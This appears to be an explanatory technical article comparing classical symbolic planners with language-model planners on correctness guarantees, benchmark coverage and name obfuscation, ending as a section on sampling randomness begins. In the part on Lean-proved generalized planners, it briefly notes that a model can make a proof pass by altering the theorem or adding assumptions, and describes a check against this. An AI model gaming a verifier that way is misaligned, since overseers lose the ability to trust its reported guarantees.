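# Reliability of language-model planners and symbolic planners: determinism, predictability and verification of plans

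## Planning tasks and the two kinds of planner

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Typical problems are routing delivery trucks, running a lift, or coordinating rovers on another planet. The field goes back to the 1960s and the mobile robot Shakey. *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the oldest established parts of AI.

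For most of that history a planner was a program that takes a formal model of the available actions and searches it for a plan. These programs are called classical planners, and a widely used one is Fast Downward, which Malte Helmert described in a 2006 article. More recently, researchers have also asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the plan directly as text. A model used this way is called a language-model planner. Both kinds of planner take a task and return a list of actions, but they produce the list in very different ways. This affects how far someone can rely on the actions to work and on the same request to return the same list again.

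### Tasks and valid plans

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses the standard definition of a planning task, a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of goal states. The transition function γ gives the state γ(s, a) that results from carrying out action a in state s. Not every action is possible in every state, so γ is undefined for some pairs; an action a is applicable in s when γ(s, a) is defined. In practice, each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

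A plan is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if each action is applicable in the state that the previous actions produced, and valid if it is executable and its last state belongs to the goal set G. Both properties depend on the action model, the formal description of what each action requires and changes.

Katz and colleagues list the strong assumptions behind classical planning: the planner knows the starting state, it can observe everything, actions take no time, and each action has exactly one outcome. Dropping an assumption leads to another branch of the field, such as probabilistic planning for uncertain outcomes or temporal planning for actions with durations. The assumption that each action has one outcome applies to the modelled world and does not imply that a planner returns the same plan each time.

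A small task with three blocks is enough to show most of what follows. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C stands on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and it has four actions: pick-up lifts a block from the table, put-down places the held block on the table, stack places it on another block, and unstack lifts a block off another block. The hand can lift a block only if nothing stands on it. This plan is valid:

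| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C in the hand; A and B on the table |
| 2 | put down C | all three on the table |
| 3 | pick up B | B in the hand; A and C on the table |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | pick up A | A in the hand; B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists, since every block has to move and each move takes two actions.

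Taking the two halves of the goal in the order they are written gives a plan that fails: unstack C, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The first four actions achieve "A on B", but the fifth is not applicable because A is now on top of B. Gerald Sussman described this arrangement in his doctoral research in the 1970s as a case that the planners of the day could not solve, which planned for each subgoal separately and then joined the results. Starting with "B on C" does not help such a planner either, because the quickest way to achieve it is to put B on C while C is still on A, which leaves A beneath both blocks. The two subgoals interfere, so a planner has to consider them together.

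### The task in PDDL

A classical planner needs the task in a formal notation, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which dates from 1998. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, PDDL was meant to let all entrants to the first International Planning Competition work from the same input. A PDDL description consists of a domain and a problem. The domain defines the actions and the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can be true or false. The problem specifies the objects, the starting state and the goal.

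Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world* is a PDDL domain for the four actions above. Its pick-up action amounts to this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty))
               (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (clear ?b))))
```

The question mark marks a parameter, so one definition covers picking up any block. The preconditions require an empty hand and a block that stands on the table with nothing on top of it. After the action the hand holds the block, and the three facts that the action required have become false. PDDL expresses such deletions with "not". The problem part for the example is equally short:

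```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Any fact missing from the starting state counts as false. The list omits `(clear a)`, for instance, so the first action cannot be picking up A. The goal names two facts and leaves everything else open. Many states can satisfy a goal like this, but only one does in this small task.

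### How Fast Downward searches

The input passes through three components in turn. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, describe them as translation, knowledge compilation and search.

The translator first replaces parameters with objects, so that pick-up becomes three actions, one for each block. It then looks for groups of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. Block A, for example, is either on the table, on B, on C or in the hand, so four true-or-false facts can become one variable with four values. A task written in such variables is in finite-domain representation. In an example from Fast Downward's translator documentation, a robot with two grippers carries four balls between two rooms. The translator turns twenty facts, which allow just over a million combinations of true and false, into seven variables with 4,050 combinations of values. Knowledge compilation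 then builds the data structures that the search needs, such as a graph for each variable showing which actions can change its value, and a quick way of listing the actions applicable in a state.

*The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) explains that the search works forwards from the starting state through the states that actions can reach. The three-block task has 22 of these states. In 13 of them the hand is empty, and in the other nine it holds one of the three blocks while the remaining two form one of three arrangements. A program could try all 22, but with ten blocks there are about 105 million states, so planners use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide where to look first.

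A common estimate comes from the planner FF, which ignores the facts that actions make false and uses the length of a plan for this easier task. In the three-block example, the shortest plan for the easier task is to unstack C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B and stack B on C. This plan has five actions, while the real task takes six. C doesn't need to be put down, because the hand still counts as empty while holding it. B can be picked up with A on top of it because B still counts as clear.

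Greedy best-first search keeps a queue of states that it has found but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest estimate. In the example, two actions are applicable at the start. Picking up B leads to a state with an estimate of 4, and unstacking C leads to one with an estimate of 5. The search therefore explores the state with B in the hand first, which is a poor choice because its true distance from the goal is 7. The only new state beyond it has B on C and C on A, and the only action there is to lift B again. The search then returns to the state with C in the hand, which is still in the queue. After C is on the table, picking up A and picking up B tie with an estimate of 3. If the search tries A first, it reaches the state with A on B, where the estimate stays at 3. It then turns to the state with B in the hand, and from there the estimates fall to 2, 1 and 0.

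For every state, the planner stores the previous state and the action that led from it. Once it reaches a goal state, it follows these links back to the start and prints the actions in forward order. The plan leaves out branches of the search that did not lead to the goal. It also cannot contain an inapplicable action, because the search follows only transitions that the action model allows. This is why the planner is sound, meaning that it returns only valid plans.

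### Satisficing and optimal planning

Greedy search does not guarantee a short plan. After following the tempting plan as far as stacking A on B, a planner can take A off, put it down, and build the tower correctly in four more actions. The resulting ten-step plan is valid. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, though lower-cost plans are better. Optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest possible cost, which means the fewest steps when every action costs the same.

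The usual method for optimal planning is the A\* algorithm. It explores states in order of f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the estimated remaining cost. If h never overestimates, the plan it finds has the lowest possible cost. This takes time, because the search has to rule out every lower-cost alternative. Even in the blocks world, as Katz and colleagues point out, finding an optimal plan is much harder than finding any valid plan. Putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up solves any blocks task, but finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Users of Fast Downward therefore choose between configurations. Unified Planning, a Python library that gives access to many planners, offers one that usually finds a plan quickly but doesn't guarantee its quality,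 and another that guarantees an optimal plan but may take much longer.

The quick configuration comes from LAMA, a satisficing planner that Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal built on Fast Downward. LAMA won its track of the 2008 planning competition. It combines the FF estimate with landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. In the three-block task, the hand must at some point hold C, since A cannot move until C is off it. Counting the landmarks still to be reached gives another estimate of the distance to the goal. LAMA keeps a separate queue for each estimate and alternates between them, so it can still explore a state early if only one of the estimates is good.

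LAMA finds a first plan with a greedy search, then looks for lower-cost plans with a series of searches that order states by w·h + g. A large weight w favours states that appear close to the goal. Each new search uses a smaller w, which gives more influence to g, the cost already incurred. Planners that keep improving their plan for as long as they run are called anytime planners.

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much the extra searching shortens plans. Both versions of LAMA were run on 102 blocks-world tasks from the competition, with 180 seconds for each task. They solved the same tasks, but their plans differed greatly in length. In the fourth group of ten tasks, the version that stops at its first plan needed 146 actions on average and the anytime version needed 65, so a planner that reliably returns valid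 plans can still return plans more than twice as long as necessary.

Seeking low-cost plans from the start can reduce the number of tasks a planner solves. Richter and Westphal found that LAMA solved fewer of the 2008 competition tasks when its FF estimate included action costs than when it ignored them. Using landmarks made up for much of this loss.

### How a language model writes a plan

A language-model planner receives the task as part of a prompt. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave their models the PDDL domain and problem, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described the rules and the situation in ordinary English and used the PDDL only to judge the answers. In both studies the model produced text, and a program extracted the actions from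 it.

The model produces this text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the last layer of the network turns the text so far into a score z_v, or logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v | text so far) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the temperature, which the user can often set. A decoding procedure then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A six-step plan takes a few dozen such selections. The procedure never looks up preconditions or computes the next state. If the model tracks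 the blocks' positions, it does so only through what it learned in training and what it has already written.

Suppose that a model has correctly written "unstack c a", "put-down c" and "pick-up", and that the next token is the name of a block. With "b" the plan can continue as in the table above, while "a" leads towards the tempting plan. Let the logits be 2 for "b" and 1 for "a", and ignore all other tokens. These figures are invented, but the effect of temperature on them is real:

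| Temperature | Probability of "b" | Probability of "a" |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

At T = 1 the model's distribution is unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the leading token, and higher ones even out the differences. The formula is undefined at T = 0, but as T approaches zero nearly all the probability moves to the top token, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. Temperature zero is therefore meant to be equivalent to greedy decoding and to give the same text every time. That text can still be wrong, since greedy decoding would have picked up A on every run if the logits had been reversed.

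Sampling carries a further risk, because at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of being selected, even an unsuitable one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step, which makes at least one such token almost certain in a text of 500 tokens. Everything after that token depends on it, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it in later text, so the example goes too far in treating a single slip as fatal. A bare list of actions leaves little room for correction, and one wrong block name is enough to make the plan invalid. Many systems limit the risk by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches p.

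Researchers have set these controls differently, so comparing their results requires some care. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used temperature 0 for nearly all calls. Göbel and colleagues chose 0.2 for the model that wrote whole plans, so that a second attempt could differ from a failed first one. Corrêa and colleagues used 0.1 with a top-p of 0.5, except for OpenAI's GPT-5, which accepts only a temperature of 1. OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not let the user set temperature, according to a table that developers compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on the company's forum.

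Reasoning models are trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before the answer. They still generate one token at a time, but in this text they can try out actions, record the resulting states and abandon a bad start before committing to a plan. Corrêa and colleagues could read this text for Google's Gemini models. On blocks-world tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the towers from there, a method that produces the six-step plan in the three-block example. On some tasks the model reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The text may resemble a search, but the model has no queue that preserves every unexplored state, and nothing guarantees that the states it writes down are the ones the action model would produce.

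The most direct way to use a language model for planning is to have it write out the whole plan, as in the experiments of Corrêa and colleagues. A model can also choose one action at a time in a simulator, as in the work of Göbel and colleagues, where it sees the state that each action produces and can start over. A third option is for the model to translate a plain-language description into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that the planner's guarantees then hold only relative to the PDDL that the model wrote. Finally, a model can write the code of a planner, such as a heuristic or a complete strategy for one family of tasks. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) favour this approach in *Planning in the LLM Era* because people can test the code once and then run it on new tasks without calling the model again.

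## Correctness: what is guaranteed and how often planners succeed

A sound planner can also be complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Soundness and completeness are guarantees that follow from how the program works, so they cover every task in the planner's input language, including tasks nobody has tried. A success rate, by contrast, is measured by running a planner on a set of tasks and counting how many it solves.

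### Why a search returns only valid plans

The proof shows by induction that every state s the search stores comes with a sequence of actions that is executable from s₀ and ends in s. At the start, the search has stored only s₀, and its sequence is empty. Now suppose the claim holds for all states stored so far, and the search explores one of them, s. It adds a new state s′ = γ(s, a) only if action a is applicable in s, so the sequence for s followed by a is executable and ends in s′. The search returns a state's sequence as a plan only if that state is a goal state, so the plan is valid.

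The correctness of a plan does not depend on the heuristic. A bad estimate wastes time by sending the search to unhelpful states, but it cannot make an inapplicable action applicable. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, a language model writes the heuristic as Python code and a classical search runs it, so the plans are correct however poor the code's estimates are.

The argument concerns the method, but a program that implements it can still contain bugs. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem in *LeanPlan*. They wrote an A\* search in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs, and proved that every plan the search returns is valid. Users still have to trust the kernel, the compiler, the code that reads the PDDL, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means.

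### Which searches are complete

Consider a search that puts every new state in its queue and stops only at a goal state or when the queue is empty. It must eventually stop, because there are finitely many states and it does not explore the same one endlessly. Now suppose that a plan exists and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_n, where s_n is a goal state. If the search stopped with an empty queue, it must have explored s₀, which put s₁ in the queue if it was not already stored. It must then have explored s₁ as well, and by the same reasoning every later state up to s_n. But the search would have stopped at s_n because it is a goal state. The search can therefore end with an empty queue only if the task has no solution.

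The order of exploration doesn't affect completeness, so breadth-first search, greedy best-first search and A\* are all complete on classical tasks. A search can become incomplete if it discards states. In the three-block example, the state with B in the hand looked best at the start. A search that kept only the best-looking state and never returned to an earlier one would put B on C, have no move except lifting B again, and stop without finding the six-step solution. It would still be sound, because it would have returned nothing false.

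A planner can safely discard dead ends, which are states from which the goal cannot be reached. In Spanner, a domain from the planning competitions, a worker collects spanners along a one-way path to a gate and must tighten the loose nuts there. Each spanner works only once, so a worker who has left too many spanners behind can no longer reach the goal, and a search can drop every such state without losing a plan. A heuristic that wrongly marked a solvable state as a dead end would make the search incomplete.

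### Why text generation guarantees neither

The induction above depends on the condition "only if action a is applicable". A language model's decoding procedure does not check this condition, so both sampling and greedy decoding can produce an invalid plan. A model may still have learned to apply preconditions correctly in nearly every case, but only testing can establish this, and testing covers only the tasks tried.

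Completeness fails because the model writes one plan and stops, with no queue of alternatives to return to if that plan is wrong. A user could keep sampling until a checking program accepts a plan. With pure sampling, every valid plan has some chance of appearing, so unlimited attempts would eventually succeed, but this guarantee is of little practical use. If a task needs 100 actions, with one right choice at each step, and the model makes that choice 90% of the time, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds. Top-p sampling can reduce the chance to zero by cutting off a token that the plan needs. If the task has no solution, the sampling never ends.

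Checking each plan restores soundness. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the validator VAL and discarded those that failed, so all the remaining plans were valid. The model and the validator together form a sound planner, though it may return no plan.

### Failing with a guarantee and succeeding without one

The usual measure of success is coverage, the number of tasks in a test set for which a planner finds a valid plan. A sound and complete planner can have poor coverage because it may need more time or memory than is available. In many domains tested in *GenePlan* (2026), Fast Downward failed to find an optimal plan within 30 minutes. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, LAMA left 156 of 360 tasks unsolved, and GPT-5, which offers no guarantees, left 155.

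Planners with equal coverage can fail in different ways. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so its user knows it failed, whereas a language model that fails usually returns a list of actions that looks like a valid plan. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) counted both kinds of failure for assistants that operate software tools. When the language model wrote the plan, 23% of turns ended with an invalid plan for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini, even after an attempt at repair. A search-based alternative ended without a plan in 11% of turns. By this count GPT-5 mini failed less often than the search, but its invalid plans are more dangerous than a missing plan if nobody checks them.

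Even on tasks where the language models never produced an invalid plan, the search was 9.8 percentage points ahead, so validity does not explain the whole difference. In tasks where one tool depends on the state left by another, many of the models' plans passed the check but had extra or misordered steps.

### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

Language models did badly on the first systematic tests of planning. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, became the standard test set. Its blocks-world tasks have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps, but the models of the time failed most of them. Some models could not solve a single task after the researchers replaced the familiar names in the tasks.

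Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who worked on PlanBench, concluded that language models produce text like the text they were trained on and do not reason from principles. He calls this "universal approximate retrieval", as quoted in PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue*. On this view, a model might suggest candidate plans, but a symbolic program would have to check them. As late as 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, an early evaluation of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, called progress on PlanBench surprisingly slow, given how many models had appeared since GPT-3.

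Reasoning models then did much better on this test. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) tested 14 models on PlanBench's blocks world. OpenAI's o4-mini returned a valid plan for 94% of the tasks, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) still cites an older finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL benchmarks, but results from this year no longer support that as a description of the best models.

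The recommendation to check language models' plans has held up better than the claim that the models cannot produce them. Pereira and colleagues accept that frontier models now compete with classical planners, but say that the models' plans still need external validation.

### How invalid plans fail

A plan is invalid if one of its actions cannot be applied when it is reached, or if every action can be applied but the final state does not satisfy the goal. Goebel and Zips (2025) measured both kinds of failure in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* They tested nine language models and Fast Downward on 93 tasks from past planning competitions. Fast Downward ran in its LAMA configuration for up to 600 seconds per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Fast Downward and five of the models solved.

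| Planner | Barman | Blocks | Elevator | Satellite | Tidybot | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.5 | 97.9 |
| GPT-o1 | 28.6 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 5.3 | 63.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | 7.1 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 5.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-o3 mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 65 | 5.3 | 58.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 45 | 100 | 45 | 5.3 | 41.9 |
| Llama 405B Instruct | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 5.4 |

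The other models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, two versions of Gemini 2 Flash, and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Fast Downward failed to solve two Tidybot tasks, in which robots tidy a house, but every plan it returned was executable from beginning to end.

In Barman, a robot bartender mixes drinks, holding one object per hand and filling only clean, empty glasses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking wrote plans of about 100 actions, close to Fast Downward's average of 99, but on average only the first 21 could be executed. In Satellite, spacecraft have to point calibrated instruments at targets. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote plans averaging 23.6 actions, of which 23.1 were executable, but it solved fewer than half the tasks because its plans mostly followed the rules without reaching the goal. GPT-o1 sometimes returned the conclusion that no solution existed instead of a plan.

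Armony and colleagues examined where plans fail by comparing plans from Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with optimal plans from Fast Downward. Across all experiments, an average of only the first 2.65 actions were executable, while the optimal plans averaged 8.4 actions. More than half of the weaker models' plans failed at the first action. The stronger models wrote many fully executable plans, but their other plans also usually failed at the start. The quality of actions did not decline steadily over the course of a plan, which is evidence against the idea that these models start well and then lose track.

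In one of their examples, a Qwen coding model produced a plan that fails at the first action, though its structure is close to that of the optimal plan. Block B stands on C, but the plan begins by taking A off C, which is impossible. Swapping A and B throughout the plan makes every action executable, but the plan still stacks C on B and then takes it off again before placing A on C. Deleting the two actions that remove C and put it down gives the optimal plan.

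Most failures were harder to fix. Swapping names, shifting actions and extracting the best parts raised the share of valid plans only from 21.9% to 27.5%, even with the optimal plan as a guide. The researchers also had a classical planner take over from the last state that a model's plan shared with the optimal one. In 52.3% of the cases where the model had taken at least one step to reach that state, the planner needed as many actions from there as from the original start.

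Armony and colleagues interpret these results as a lack of evidence for reasoning. That seems fair for the small models they tested, such as the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which had a success rate of 1%. It is harder to reconcile with o4-mini's 94%, and some of the low scores may come from the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 31% on these tasks of five blocks or fewer, yet Corrêa and colleagues found that the same model solved 28 of 45 blocks-world tasks that were mostly far larger. Prompts, output limits and the way the plan is extracted from the text can all affect success rates.

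Several studies distinguish obeying the rules from reaching the goal, and find that rule-following improves more easily. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2025) found that asking a model to reason step by step made more of its plans executable but few more of them valid. Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching long stretches of a reference plan improved both. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on 1,040 questions, each about a single aspect of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about whether an action is applicable and what it changes, but did little for questions about whether a state is reachable or which facts must hold at some point in every plan. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the study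 doesn't show whether frontier models have the same weakness.

The questions came from a test set introduced in *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026). In that paper, the models scored below 65%, with a few exceptions. They were poor even at listing the actions applicable in a given state, which a classical planner does at every step of its search.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. The tasks are much larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task and no access to tools, and VAL checked whether each plan was valid.

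The classical planners were LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. In the 2023 competition, DecStar won the track for finding plans quickly and Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The last two columns are for tasks with obfuscated names.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
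|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
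| Total (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 245 of 360, against 234 for Scorpion Maidu. Among the GPT models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The models also wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5 for Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors. *SokoBench* (Monti, 2026), however, found that reasoning models did worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution needed more than 25 moves. Plan length alone evidently does not set a fixed limit for the strongest models, at least in domains with a regular pattern.

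Results varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but in Rovers, where several vehicles collect samples and send back images, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. Spanner has a simple solution, which is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and use a different one for each nut. A model that writes this out as a procedure can follow it for a task of any size. The FF estimate is misleading in Spanner because it ignores the facts that actions make false. It treats a used spanner as still usable, so one spanner appears to be enough for every nut, and the estimate does little to guide the search towards collecting more before walking on. LAMA, which relies on that estimate, solved only 15 of the Spanner tasks.

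A lead of 11 tasks is therefore fragile. Without Spanner and Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 181. Choosing the best of the three classical planners for each domain in hindsight gives 253 tasks, more than any single system solved. Each task was attempted only once, so chance also affects the totals. Even so, the best language model now performs in the same range as the best classical planners, which no model did two years earlier.

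It reaches that range with far more computing resources. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. The extra resources may be justified only where a classical planner fails or where no PDDL model exists.

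Smaller models and less formal tasks also give more modest results. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on tasks described in English, over 1,800 episodes. When the models had to plan and act online, success rates fell to 40% or less for all four. The choice of model made more difference than the prompting method or the agent design.

The newest model in published comparisons of this breadth appears to be Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coverage could well be higher for newer models, given the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. More recent planning work with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has used the model differently, to write programs that plan.

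### What happens when the names mean nothing

Obfuscation replaces names in a planning task, such as "pick-up" and "block", with random strings but keeps the structure of the preconditions, effects and solutions. If a model plans by recalling familiar text, it should perform very badly on the obfuscated task. A classical planner is unaffected because it only checks whether two names are the same.

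Meaningful names clearly help language models, since every model that could solve any tasks solved fewer without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 tasks to 231, Gemini 3 Pro from 233 to 203, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost under 6% and still came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it saw through the disguise in four of the eight domains. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example identifying a grid with boxes to push as Sokoban. It never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If recognition explained its success, its score should have collapsed in the four domains it did not recognise. Instead, the score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and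 from 141 to 134 in the others. This is strong evidence against simple recall of a known domain, but it does not rule out that training on similar problems taught the model methods that carry over.

Other experiments confirm that names can strongly affect how well less capable models plan. Debnath and colleagues renamed the predicates of a blocks world step by step, leaving every optimal plan unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model always gave an answer, but it produced more malformed and inapplicable actions. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a study of robot planning, language models planning directly solved none of the tasks in two renamed versions of the blocks world.

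Language-model planners may fail partly because they have trouble understanding the task. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that o4-mini solved 60% of the tasks in an obfuscated domain, and 98% when asked to translate the names back into meaningful ones, although the underlying problem was the same. This dependence on names is a reliability problem for users because companies name things in their own ways, so a planner can fail on a task that it would solve if the task were described differently.

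### Optimal plans and proofs about whole domains

Language models are better suited to satisficing planning than to optimal planning, because a validator can make up for their lack of a validity guarantee. A program can confirm that a plan is valid by following it once, but confirming that it is optimal requires ruling out every better plan. Corrêa and colleagues know of no purely generative method that guarantees optimal plans, and they consider classical planners' advantage in optimal planning decisive.

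A\* guarantees that any plan it returns has the lowest possible cost, C\*, provided that its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Until A\* finishes, its queue contains a state on a lowest-cost plan that it has reached at the lowest cost. For that state, f = g + h (the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost) is at most C\*. A goal state reached by a higher-cost plan has an f above C\*, so A\* explores the state on the lowest-cost plan first and cannot return the higher-cost plan.

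Language models now contribute to this kind of planning too. In LeanPlan, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for a domain together with a proof that it is admissible, and the Lean kernel checks the proof. The model has to show that h(s) = 0 in every goal state, and that for every action a leading from s to s′,

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′)

where c(a) is the cost of the action. Applying this inequality along any plan from s to a goal state s_n gives

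h(s) ≤ c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_n) + h(s_n) = cost of the plan

so h(s) cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest plan either. For Miconic the model found h = 2W + R + F. W is the number of passengers still waiting, R the number in the lift, and F the number of other floors that the lift must still visit. A waiting passenger has to board and leave, which takes two actions, and a passenger in the lift only has to leave. No single action reduces the sum by more than one. With one passenger waiting on another floor for a ride to a third, h is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and the task does take four actions.

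Within 300 seconds per task, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, the leading optimal planner, found 221. Much of the gain came from the Spanner domain, but LeanPlan also led without it, by 209 to 191. Writing the heuristic and proof cost about $17 per domain, and solving new tasks required no more calls to the model. A guarantee does not ensure high coverage, and even LeanPlan left more than two thirds of the tasks unsolved. LeanPlan also rejects tasks that violate the assumptions of a proof, which happened with three of 1,170 test tasks.

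In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write one program per domain that takes any task and returns a plan without search, like the procedure for Spanner above. Earlier Python programs of this kind had solved every test task in 14 domains, but those tests did not guarantee success on other tasks. The new programs are in Lean, and each needs a proof that for every permitted task the plan is executable and reaches the goal. Since a model can make a proof pass by altering the theorem or adding an assumption, the system checks that the final code contains the original theorem statement and relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

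It obtained accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains. In those domains, a program written by a language model has guarantees for tasks of any size, which the model's own plans lack. The user has to specify which tasks are permitted, for instance that a Spanner task has at least as many spanners as nuts, and the proof does not cover tasks outside those conditions.

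## Determinism: why one prompt can give different plans

A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Whether a planner is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. Someone who uses a language model through a provider's interface controls the prompt and perhaps the temperature. But the output also depends on random numbers, how the provider's computers carry out the arithmetic, and which version of the model is running. Any of these can change the plan even when the prompt stays the same.

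People often conflate these sources of variation, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, but the sources need different remedies. For instance, someone who runs a model can make its random choices repeat, but this does not stop a provider from replacing the model.

### Random choices during sampling

At any temperature above zero, the decoding procedure draws each token at random. It gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but depends only on a starting value called the seed.

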